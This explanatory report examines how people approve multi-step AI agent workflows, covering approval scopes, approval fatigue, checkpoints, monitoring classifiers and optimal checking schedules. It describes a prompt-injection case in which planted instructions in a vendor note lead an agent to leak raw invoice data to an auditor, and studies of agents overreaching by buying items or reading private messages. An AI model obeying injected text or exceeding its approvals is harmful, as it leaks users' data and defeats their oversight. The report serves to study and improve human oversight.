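# One approval for several workflow steps, and the authority left when only some are done

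## What does a person approve when approving several steps at once?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as reading files, running commands, calling other services and sending messages. Most tasks worth delegating take several actions, some of which spend money or reach other people. The person who sets the task can require the agent to get approval before every action, before each group of actions, or only once, for the whole plan. Fewer approvals save the person time but leave more to the agent. They also create a problem that hardly arises when each action is approved separately. If the run stops with only some steps done, someone has to work out what the original approval still allows.

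Brokers and employees left jobs half finished well before AI existed, and database engineers have long had to decide what happens to a set of updates when one fails. Software agents have made the problem routine because they take so many steps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes how a single request to a coding agent, such as reworking an application's login code, can set off dozens of approval prompts, one for each file write, command and call to an outside service. People faced with that many prompts are tempted to combine them, or to click through them without reading (approval fatigue).

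### Permission and approval

A *principal* is the person or organisation that wants the work and supplies the authority for it. An *agent*, human or software, acts for the principal. Security engineers often use "principal" more broadly, for any party that can hold rights. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), for example, counts users, agents and services as principals. In law and economics, the word means the party on whose behalf others act, which is the more useful sense for deciding who can give approval.

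This report uses Zhou and Zhang's definitions for the remaining terms. *Authority* is the range of resources an agent may use and effects it may produce. A *permission* is one specific operation or access that a system's rules allow. A *grant* gives the agent conditional use of part of the principal's authority, and it cannot exceed what the principal's organisation allows. An *approval* is a person's explicit yes, which permits a sensitive operation or widens a grant.

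Their example shows why the last two matter. A user asks an assistant to prepare a report from a set of approved records, get a review of the draft, and send the result to a named recipient. The assistant has permission to read the records, but that permission does not let it pass them to an outside service for processing, which would disclose them to another party, or share the draft with a second agent for review. When the draft is ready, the assistant may have a working email tool, the right file and the right address but still have no authority to send anything, because the grant covers a reviewed report and nobody has approved this one yet.

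Some products have separate settings for what an agent can technically do and when it must ask for approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual page for the coding agent Codex, calls these the sandbox mode and the approval policy. In the standard preset, Codex edits files in the project folder without asking, but asks before it edits anything outside the folder or uses the network. A user can also turn off approval requests and leave the sandbox on. Codex then works without approvals, but it cannot ask to go beyond the sandbox's limits. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule that denies an action blocks it in every mode, even if the user approves the action in the conversation.

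### How far one yes reaches

The narrowest approval covers one action, once. Any wider approval is a *combined approval*, which covers two or more steps. A batch approval covers several related actions that the person sees together, and a plan approval covers a whole course of work, often only in outline. A session approval covers every action of a certain type until the session ends, and a standing rule covers them until somebody withdraws it. A person approving a batch or a plan can at least read a list beforehand, but when someone grants a session approval or sets a standing rule, nobody knows how many actions it will cover.

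A single prompt can offer approvals of different sizes. When Anthropic's Claude Code wants to run a project's tests, the prompt shows one command, `npm test`, and up to three ways to approve it. A plain yes runs the command once. A second option also stops further prompts for any command that begins with those words, and Claude Code saves that rule in a settings file that applies to every later session in the same repository. The third runs the command and switches the session to a mode in which another model reviews most later actions in the user's place. For file edits, the broader approval lasts only until the session ends. Codex similarly lets a user approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session, according to OpenAI's (2026) account of its own use of the tool.

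How much a person approves depends on the answer they pick, so the prompt alone does not show it. A single prompt can also collect several separate approvals. LangChain, a framework for building agents, can pause several actions and present them to a person in one batch, but it requires a separate decision on each, in the order they appear.

Anthropic sensibly has Claude Code offer the wider approval options only when the prompt can display everything they would allow. Even so, the person approves a pattern of words. `npm test` runs whatever script the project stores under that name, and the script can change after the approval. If a developer picks "don't ask again" for a line that strings several commands together, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, up to five rules. From then on the agent may run any one of those parts without the others, even if the developer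 wanted them run only in combination.

Plan approvals vary just as much. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the project and writes a proposal, and edits to the source normally stay blocked until the user accepts it. The user can accept it in two ways. One lets the agent start work with the second model as reviewer. The other still requires the user to approve each edit, so accepting the plan approves a direction but none of the changes. In xAI's coding tool, the user must review the plan even when the setting that approves everything else is on.

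Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, has a loose approval requirement by default. According to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*, Devin presents its plan, waits thirty seconds for feedback, and then goes ahead. Users can select "Wait for my approval" to make it wait for an answer. Without that setting, a user who has left the desk has not explicitly approved anything, but Devin proceeds as if they had.

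### What deployed systems ask

Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products as of April 2026, along with 59 papers and 26 security plugins. Fifteen of the products stop during the run and ask a person, 16 let the user set boundaries such as permitted folders or network addresses, and 14 let someone write rules for the agent in advance. Most mature products use all three methods.

Approval usually covers a single command or tool call. According to the paper, Claude Code, the general-purpose agent Manus, the code editors Cursor and Windsurf, and GitHub's Copilot CLI ask by default about each command, while LangChain and ChatGPT's Actions feature ask about each tool call. The paper cites Devin and a research design named ACE as examples of approval for a whole plan, and only IsolateGPT, another research system, for batches. Copilot CLI also offers session-wide approval, and the paper interprets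 Claude Code's "always allow" option the same way. Codex doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because it lets actions run inside the sandbox and asks when one would cross the boundary.

These figures record which mechanisms a product ships, but a user may have turned them off. The evidence is mostly public documentation. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the material, then one coded the rest and the other spot-checked it. The makers' manuals differ from Wang and colleagues' account in two ways. What the researchers class as session approval in Claude Code is, for shell commands, a standing rule that remains in force after the session ends. Plan approval is also available in more products than the ones they cite for it.

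By November 2026, Anthropic had made "auto mode" the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in the editor VS Code. In this mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews most commands before they run and blocks those that go beyond the user's request. Claude Code returns to asking the person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer as an option, but still sends approval requests to the user by default. Such a reviewer may well stop many bad actions, but its decision to allow an action is not approval by the principal, because no person has said yes to that action. A person who chooses such a mode has at most approved a large, loosely defined set of actions, and it is unclear whether someone who never changed the default has approved even that.

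When the classifier in auto mode blocks an action and the user replies that it is fine, Anthropic has the classifier check how specific the approval is. "You can force-push" does not lift the block, because the user has not named the branch whose history the command would overwrite. An approval that names the branch covers only that one action, and the classifier blocks the next one unless the user made clear that the approval was a standing one.

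### Approvals and checkpoints

All of these are permissions for work still to come. A *checkpoint* is a planned stop where a person inspects work the agent has already done before it continues. The two are easy to confuse because they can look identical on a screen.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents on its servers, gives a clear example of an approval. A program receives an expense claim, checks that the amount is above zero, and waits up to seven days for someone to approve it. It processes the claim only after approval. If nobody answers, the sample code reports that it is escalating the claim to a manager and stops with an error, so silence has the opposite effect to the one in Devin's default. If the approver says no, there is no payment to reverse, because no money has moved.

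A checkpoint comes later than an approval and can do less. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent edits files freely and the developer reviews the changes afterwards. That is often good enough for text files, because the developer can restore the old version. Reviewing a bank transfer afterwards can reveal a mistake and prevent the next one, but it cannot stop the money from leaving. Cloudflare lists payments, deletions and messages to outsiders among the operations that need human oversight, and for all of these it matters a good deal whether a person reviews the action before or after it happens.

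A single stop can be both a checkpoint and an approval. When Devin finishes its code, it submits the changes for review before they join the shared codebase. The reviewer inspects what Devin wrote, which is a checkpoint, and decides whether the merge may go ahead, which is an approval. Wang and colleagues use "checkpoint" both for this stop and for Devin's plan review, where there is no finished work to inspect.

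### Three invoices

Suppose the owner of a small firm, the principal, asks an agent to settle three supplier invoices totaling 10,000 dollars: 4,000 to supplier A, 2,500 to B and 3,500 to C. For each supplier, the agent must make the payment, mark the invoice as paid in the firm's ledger, and email the supplier to confirm payment, for a total of nine steps. The agent's bank login may allow it to transfer any sum in the account to anyone, and its email account may allow it to write to anyone, but these are permissions, and the owner has not yet approved any payment.

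| Size of approval | What the owner says yes to | Yeses for the nine steps | What else it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | "Pay A 4,000 dollars" | Nine | Nothing |
| Batch, by kind of step | "Make these three payments, 10,000 dollars in all" | Three: payments, ledger entries, emails | Nothing |
| Batch, by supplier | "Pay A 4,000 dollars, mark it paid, email A" | Three: A, B, C | Nothing |
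| Whole plan | All nine steps, as listed | One | Nothing, if the plan names suppliers and sums |
| Session | "Allow supplier payments until this session ends", and the same for entries and emails | Three | A fourth invoice that arrives the same afternoon |
| Standing rule | "Pay supplier invoices without asking", and the same for entries and emails | Three the first time, none afterwards | Next month's invoices, and every later month's |

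The number of yeses turns out to be a poor guide to how much the owner has given away. A batch by kind of step, a session approval and a first set of standing rules all take three answers on the day. Under the batch, a fourth invoice needs a new yes; under the other two the agent simply pays it, and unless the owner has written a ceiling into the approval, the 10,000 dollars limits nothing. The plan approval has a soft spot of its own. If the plan reads "settle the outstanding invoices" in place of three names and three sums, the agent decides what counts as outstanding. (Whether a yes fixes every detail or sets limits is a separate choice from its size.)

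The two ways of dividing a batch also show the owner different things. If the steps are grouped by kind, the owner sees the payments side by side and can compare their total with the bank balance. If they are grouped by supplier, the owner sees all the steps for supplier A together, but has to add up the payments across suppliers without help. If the owner approves only the three payments, the money leaves the account while the ledger still lists three unpaid invoices. If the owner approves only supplier A's steps, the agent can finish with A while B and C wait.

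Suppose the owner approves the whole plan at once. The agent pays A, marks the invoice and sends the email. Then the bank refuses the payment to B, and the run stops with 6,000 of the 10,000 dollars unspent. A's supplier is unaffected by whether C gets paid, but B's email would be false without B's payment. Should one approval have covered all nine steps? And does that approval still allow the agent to pay C or try B again, or must it wait for the owner to come back?

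## Do people judge better when steps are combined or shown one by one?

Nine separate prompts would give the owner of the small firm the most control over the three invoices if the owner read the ninth as carefully as the first, but most people don't seem to do that. Even a careful reader can miss a problem, because some actions are wrong only in light of what the agent did several steps earlier, and a prompt for a single action doesn't show those earlier steps. These are good reasons to doubt step-by-step approval, but they don't establish that people judge a combined approval any better, and there is little direct evidence on that.

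### Approval fatigue

Concern about habituation, the weakening of a response as the same stimulus repeats, predates AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the earlier research. In a 2010 field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell found that people accepted consent dialogs by rule of thumb when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few Android users noticed or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt found that the effect of a browser warning depends heavily on its design, so the problem isn't equally bad everywhere.

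The best current numbers come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in them. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts they see. (*The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article on the same feature, gives an earlier figure of 93 percent.) That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are routine and a developer who read every one closely might also approve 97 in 100. A better test is how often users approve the rare bad command.

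Anthropic tested that case with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. The classifier in auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused six that the classifier let through.

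The fall from 17 to 5 percent suggests that each prompt makes later ones less useful, and any calculation of how often to stop should include that effect. The evidence is limited, though. Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the dangerous command was random, and people who click without reading get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented in the late figure. The testers also had none of their own code at risk. The early figure is arguably more worrying than the late one, because five in six testers approved the dangerous command before they had much time to tire, so reducing the number of prompts would not by itself have prevented those approvals.

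When users are asked to approve every step, they also tend to turn off some of the prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written their own rule to allow some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allow anything that begins with the name of a programming language's interpreter, which amounts to allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. If a company insists on a prompt for every action, its users may therefore end up approving nearly everything in advance, which grants much broader authority than approving a sensible batch or plan would.

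### How habits change with experience

Anthropic's usage data from earlier in 2026 is more encouraging. According to Resilient Cyber, people with fewer than fifty sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically about 20 percent of the time, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newcomers, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). They seem to be watching the agent and stepping in instead of approving actions beforehand.

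Some of the shift may have little to do with trust. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that Claude Code then required manual approval by default, so some users may have been setting it up the way they had always wanted. Watching, like a checkpoint, can also come too late to stop a payment. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) similarly says that intervention is meaningful only if the user can act before small deviations become consequential failures.

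People who review an agent's finished code also tend to approve more of it over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code submissions from AI agents on GitHub, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Comments on particular lines of code dropped by 22 percent from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over those months, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

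Either habituation or better code could produce this pattern. The agents all received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They interpret the fall in comments as a sign of declining effort, which is reasonable but not conclusive, because reviewers who find fewer problems also have less to write. Of the reviewers, 52 percent became more approving and 28 percent became less so, and the average change was about a quarter of a standard deviation. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up on the wording of review comments, raises the possibility that a shift this small does not measurably change the language reviewers use.

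### Harmless steps in a forbidden sequence

Hossain and colleagues describe a failure that would get past even a reviewer who never tires. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to an external auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, and it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has already allowed the email tool and approved the recipient, and the file name looks normal. If the user says yes, the auditor gets the data that the user had said to hold back.

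Hossain and colleagues call this a *cumulative violation*, which a reviewer can recognize only by relating the proposed action to earlier events or to the origin of the files involved. A *local violation* is visible in the proposed action itself, as when the agent asks to send money to a prohibited recipient. A prompt that shows the exact recipient and amount gives the reviewer a fair chance of catching a local violation, but adding detail about the next action will not reveal a cumulative one.

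The same problem can arise without an attacker. If the bank pays supplier B its 2,500 dollars but the confirmation gets lost, the agent may ask to pay B again. The second prompt would look identical to the first, with the right supplier, the right sum and a real invoice. To spot the duplicate, the owner would need to know that the agent had already sent the money.

Approving related steps together helps the owner catch some mistakes, because the steps appear side by side. But a combined approval given in advance would not have caught the auditor problem. The plan would have contained a harmless-looking line about sending a summary, and the raw rows got into the file only after the run began. The reviewer needs the history at the moment of the decision, however many steps the original approval covered.

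### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

Hossain and colleagues built an approval screen to supply that history, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. A monitor records the agent's actual calls and their effects, and ignores the agent's own account of them. It also tracks where each file came from. If the agent writes a file $z'$ after reading inputs $z_1, \dots, z_k$, the monitor gives the new file at least the combined ancestry $\mathcal{L}$ of all of them:

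$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \mathcal{L}(z_1) \cup \dots \cup \mathcal{L}(z_k)$$

The agent can't remove the connection to the raw invoices by renaming the file or copying it twice. That connection alone isn't enough to decide the auditor case, because genuine totals also come from the raw rows. The monitor therefore has to compare how the agent derived the file with the user's restriction. It then returns "allowed", "violation", or, if its record is incomplete, "unknown".

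The screen quotes the user's original restriction and lists the relevant history and the exact pending action. It connects them in a short statement that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement, but does not see the verdict and has to decide whether the restriction rules out the action.

To test the screen, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six on benign requests and six on malicious ones, for 960 decisions in total. The workflows had up to 12 steps and involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement.

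| Interface | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The tool's full arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | Also the user's restriction and every earlier event, in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
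| Consent Ledger | The same facts as the log, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence, and the benefit of organizing it is less certain. People approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log, which held the same facts. After adjustment for task, workflow length, trial order, and differences between people and scenarios, the difference was −7.9 percentage points (95 percent credible interval −19.7 to 3.8), so the true effect could be large, zero or slightly harmful. The time saving of about five seconds per decision is somewhat more certain, with an interval that just excludes zero. The fall in benign approvals suggests that some of the gain came from general caution, but overall accuracy rose from 68.3 percent with the conventional prompt to 80.8 percent with the ledger.

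The ledger didn't help people catch violations that depended on a chain of several intermediate steps. They approved 7 of 30 with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. The numbers are small, but one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files.

Unpaid volunteers in a 20-minute session are poor stand-ins for professional payment approvers, and half of the requests they saw were malicious. A real approver might see one bad request in a thousand and could get used to saying yes in between. Hossain and colleagues also did not preregister the study, meaning they had not publicly fixed their analysis before seeing the data. They therefore present the comparisons as exploratory, and the ledger's advantage needs a repeat test before anyone relies on it.

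A more basic limit is that the experiment did not test combined approval. It varied the evidence people saw, but every participant, on every interface, approved or rejected a single action. The results support putting the relevant history next to the approval button, but they don't show whether approving nine steps at once is safer than approving them one by one.

The researchers also tested the monitor without any people. Two small language models carried out 120 malicious runs each. They completed an unauthorized action in 52 and 58 of the runs when nothing stopped them, and in 6 and 7 when the monitor could block actions. Blocking also reduced the number of completed benign runs by four out of 120 for each model. In a separate check, the full monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 without its memory of earlier events. This difference is the paper's best evidence that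 step-by-step review misses something important, since a monitor with no memory is much like a person who sees only the next action. However, the monitor depends on a complete record. With parts of the record missing, it detected 51 of 80 violations, and blocking every unknown case cut completed benign work to 76.7 percent.

### Plans against single actions

No published experiment appears to directly compare approving a whole plan once with approving each of its actions separately. The available evidence is usage data and two experiments that each come close to making this comparison.

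Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they see and only 3 percent of individual permission prompts. People clearly engage more with plans, but the 39 percent doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch. A user who rejects a plan may only want a different design. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, one of the answers to a finished plan is "Keep planning", which sends the user's comments back for another round. A plan also gives people far more to have opinions about than a prompt to list the files in a folder.

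He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) came close to the missing comparison in *Plan-Then-Execute*. They gave 248 people six tasks, including a currency exchange and a credit card repayment, and a simulated assistant that ran on GPT-3.5, a very weak model by current standards. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan before it ran, some could check each action as it came up and accept, correct or replace it, and others could do both or neither. Participants who worked only on the plan were rather like plan approvers, while those who worked only on the actions were more like people answering prompts.

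In the study by He and colleagues, participants could rewrite the plan or the action, so the results measure both how well they judged and how well they repaired mistakes. The researchers found that involvement could fix flawed plans and errors in execution, though in some tasks it made the plan worse. It also increased mental effort, lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and did not make their trust more accurate. The researchers counted trust in a plan as accurate if a person trusted one that experts had given full marks or distrusted one that scored lower. They suspect that plausible but wrong plans misled people. This is a problem for plan approval because language models are very good at producing plausible plans.

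The nearest controlled test compares single approvals with standing rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise the same simulated day of 18 agent actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. A second decided only on the actions a model referred to it. The third began by writing four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and opening private data, and set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never".

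People who judged every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach, while those who wrote rules blocked about 40 percent (97 of 245 actions). The adjusted difference was 20.1 percentage points (interval 8.1 to 32.1). Rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

The rules were not especially permissive, since participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 they wrote. Most of the overreaching actions therefore still reached them as ordinary prompts, and they approved 133 of 199 (67 percent). The group that judged every action approved 40.3 percent of the same kinds of action. If fatigue alone explained the difference, the rule writers would have approved less, because they had fewer prompts to read. The comparison isn't entirely fair because it leaves out actions covered by a "never" rule, but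 the rule writers' overall blocking rate is still lower when those are counted. Perhaps people who have written a rule feel that they have already done the vetting, but Yan's data can't establish the reason.

Yan's result gives reason to doubt that fewer prompts mean better answers, but it does not refute approval fatigue. The session took about 11 minutes, with no real money or messages at stake, and its 18 prompts were far fewer than the fifty after which Anthropic's testers did worst. Yan also added some participants to the rules group after the original random assignment, although the gap was similar without them. A rule about "spending money" is much vaguer than a list of three suppliers and three sums, so a well-specified plan could easily do better than these rules.

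### Faster review and false confidence

People's sense of how well they are doing is little help in choosing between these arrangements. Yan's participants reported high control in all three groups, including the one that let most of the overreach through. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, participants' confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while how often they detected defects varied widely. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

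A better display can make this problem worse. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent works in a web browser. In the first study, participants used the existing display, a long list of the agent's steps with summaries in between, and missed small but important errors. Ten of twelve attempts to compare annual aquarium passes with day tickets ended in a wrong answer. One participant believed a log entry saying the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, though the browser showed two.

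For the final study, the researchers designed a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. These estimates are rough because the study had 12 participants, but they are a good reason not to judge an approval screen by how quickly people get through it or how sure they feel afterwards.

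Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had compared three kinds of summary, and people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a list of what the task required. All of these people were reviewing finished work and could see the answer. Someone approving a plan can see only the process, and a plan as vague as "settle the outstanding invoices" sounds reasonable however much the agent would pay.

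## How often should a workflow stop for a human check?

A person can inspect an agent's finished steps once at the end of a run or at several points along the way. Each check takes time, but a late one may reveal that the agent went wrong at the second step and built everything else on the mistake. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) uses this trade-off to calculate where to place the checks so that the user spends as little time as possible. All of its checks are checkpoints, which work well for a shopping cart but are not enough for payments.

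### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Zhou and colleagues began by watching eight people use three existing agents (Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use) on five tasks. One task was to turn scanned invoices into a spreadsheet and email it. The participants checked every step of their first task and only the final result of the other four. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but checking every step didn't appeal either. One participant said, "I'd rather do it myself."

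When something had gone wrong, most of them followed the same routine. They *confirmed* whether the final screenshot matched what they had wanted. If it didn't, they *diagnosed* the problem by going through the record from the beginning until they found the first wrong step. In one run, the agent logged that it had selected July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9. They then *corrected* the agent by telling it how to fix that step, and waited while it *redid* the work from there to the end.

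The exceptions included one participant who knew the cooking game Overcooked well and skipped straight to the suspicious part of the record, and some people who preferred to download a file with a small error and fix it themselves. Eight participants are enough to suggest a model, but not to show how most users check an agent's work.

### The formula

Suppose the task has $N$ steps and the user has verified that the first $i$ are right. The next check will come after step $j$. $T[i,j]$ is the user's expected time from that point until the whole task is correctly finished:

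$$T[i,j] = c_j + P(i,j)\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} F(i,m)\left(\sum_{k=i+1}^{m} d_k + f_m + \sum_{k=m}^{j} r_k + V(m-1)\right)$$

The first term, $c_j$, is the time the user spends confirming the result at step $j$, whether or not there is an error.

The second term covers the case where every step since the last check is correct. This happens with probability $P(i,j)$, the product of the success rates of steps $i+1$ to $j$. The user then continues from step $j$, and $V(j) = \min_k T[j,k]$ is the expected time from there with the best choice of next check. The task ends at step $N$, so $V(N) = 0$.

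The sum has one term for each step $m$ that could be the first to go wrong. $F(i,m)$ is the probability that all the steps before $m$ succeed and $m$ fails. The user then checks the steps in order up to and including $m$, spending $d_k$ on each, and spends $f_m$ explaining the correction. The agent redoes steps $m$ to $j$, taking $r_k$ for each, because in this model one wrong step spoils all the later ones. The last state known to be right is now $m-1$, so the remaining time is $V(m-1)$. The corrected step can fail again with the same probability as before.

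The formula leaves out the agent's first pass through the steps, which takes the same time under any schedule. Zhou and colleagues also drop the correction time $f_m$ when they compute a schedule, since the user has to explain each correction no matter when the error is found. A program can then find the best schedule by working backwards from the last step and storing the best next check for each position.

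### Two steps by hand

Take a task with two steps, each with success probability $p$. Every confirmation, diagnosis and redo costs one unit, and correction is free. Let $A$ be the expected time to finish once the user has verified the first step. The user confirms the second step and, if it is wrong, diagnoses it, has the agent redo it, and is back in the same position:

$$A = 1 + (1-p)(1 + 1 + A), \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = \frac{3-2p}{p}$$

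If the user checks after each step, the first step is the same problem as the second, and the total is $2A = (6-4p)/p$.

With a single check at the end, the total $E$ has two error cases. If the first step was wrong, the user diagnoses one step, the agent redoes two, and the task starts over. If only the second was wrong, the user diagnoses two steps, the agent redoes one, and $A$ remains:

$$E = 1 + (1-p)(1 + 2 + E) + p(1-p)(2 + 1 + A), \qquad \text{so} \qquad E = \frac{7-5p-p^2}{p}$$

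At a success rate of $p = 0.9$, the single check takes $1.69/0.9 \approx 1.88$ units and checking each step takes $2.4/0.9 \approx 2.67$. At $p = 0.5$, checking each step takes less, at $4/0.5 = 8$ units compared with $4.25/0.5 = 8.5$ for the single check. The two are equal when $p^2 + p = 1$, which gives a success rate of about 0.62.

These totals apply if the user keeps the same schedule after an error. In the full formula, the user can switch to the better schedule at that point. This lowers the higher total slightly, to 2.59 at 0.9 and 8.25 at 0.5, but doesn't change which schedule has the lower total.

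### Longer tasks

The paper's example has five steps with success rates of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, again with unit costs. According to Zhou and colleagues, a user who has verified step 1 should check again after step 2, after step 3 and at the end. The printed formula doesn't quite reproduce this schedule, because it gives about 3.2 units for going straight from step 2 to the end and 3.7 with a stop after step 3. The published schedule may come from a slightly different version of the calculation. Either way, the early, unreliable steps justify closer checking than the later ones.

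Simulations of a 16-step image-editing task show the same pattern. When Zhou and colleagues gave four middle steps a lower success rate than the rest, the best schedule put more of its checks there. When all steps had the same success rate, and it was 0.7 or less, the best schedule placed a check after nearly every step. The number of checks fell quickly above 0.8, and at 0.99 only the final one was left. The best schedule therefore goes out of date as agents become more reliable and need fewer checks. The paper describes agents that succeed on roughly 30 to 60 percent of long benchmark tasks, but those figures date from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5.

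Engineers solved a similar problem long ago for programs that run for days and save their progress in case of a crash. The best interval between saves grows with the square root of the time each save takes, so if saving takes four times as long, the program should save half as often. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar rule for language-model agents that return to the last checkpoint when a check fails. In tests on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the paper's forecasts identified the cheapest interval at every price of checking tested. But a program did the checking in those tests, and people can get tired or lose track of what they are looking for, so the result only partly applies to human checks.

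### The experiment

To test the schedule on people, Zhou and colleagues had 48 participants supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played Overcooked. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut average completion time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.54 percent, and 39 of the 48 participants (81 percent) preferred them.

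| Task | Steps | Success rate assumed per step | Time saved with intermediate checks | Error-free runs at that success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.44% | 34% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.46% | 32% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.64% | 31% |

The comparison includes only runs with an error and leaves out the one error-free run each participant had. The last column, the success rate raised to the number of steps, gives the expected share of runs without errors. At the assumed success rates, this is about a third, and the extra checks would only add time to those runs. The average saving in ordinary use would therefore be smaller than 13.54 percent.

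The time saved also depended heavily on how early the error came. Intermediate checks cut completion time by about 29 percent when the error came early and about 2 percent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 percent when it came late. They made each confirmation 38 percent faster on average, because people had fewer new steps to consider. The two-step calculation leaves out this advantage because it counts every confirmation as one unit, no matter how much work the user has to review.

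No participant tried checking after every step, so the experiment shows only that some intermediate checks beat none. The evidence against very frequent checks comes from a simulation. Zhou and colleagues compared their model's schedule with randomly placed checks, from about one per task to one at nearly every step, with 5,000 runs for each setting. Tasks took longer with very few or very many checks, and the model's schedule did slightly better than the best random setting. But the simulation makes the same assumptions as the model about how errors spread and how people find them, so it can't test those assumptions.

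### When errors disappear or go unnoticed

Agents often recover from a wrong step. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of computer-use and web agents and identified 1,403 errors. The agents recovered from 725 of these without help, often within a few steps. In 172 cases, the record contained no sign that the agent had noticed the error. The recovery rate was 55 percent on tasks in desktop and browser applications and 33 percent on a separate set of web tasks, though the two sets also used different models.

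If half of all errors resolve themselves, a schedule built on the formula will stop the run too often. Duan and colleagues suggest intervening mainly when recovery looks unlikely, and they trained a system to predict from the last few steps whether a run will recover. This makes sense for work inside a document, but it is riskier for an agent that sends emails. An agent that emails the wrong supplier can recover by emailing the right one, but the first supplier still has the message.

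The model assumes that a check always reveals an error if there is one, but approval fatigue gives good reason to doubt this when prompts are frequent. A missed error also misdirects later diagnosis, because the model treats every step before a confirmed state as correct and starts any later search from that point. Someone who overlooks a wrong invoice amount at the first check would then search for the cause among later steps that were fine. The formula also has no category for results that are merely debatable, such as when an agent books a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links.

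### The cost of interruptions and mistakes

The model counts only time, so a 20-second check of a grocery list counts the same as a 20-second check of a bank transfer. Participants didn't weigh all checks equally. One wanted frequent checks for something elaborate like planning a trip and only a final check for groceries. But people also judged shopping to be easy, while the agents often failed at it, so their sense of what needs checking can't reliably replace measured error rates.

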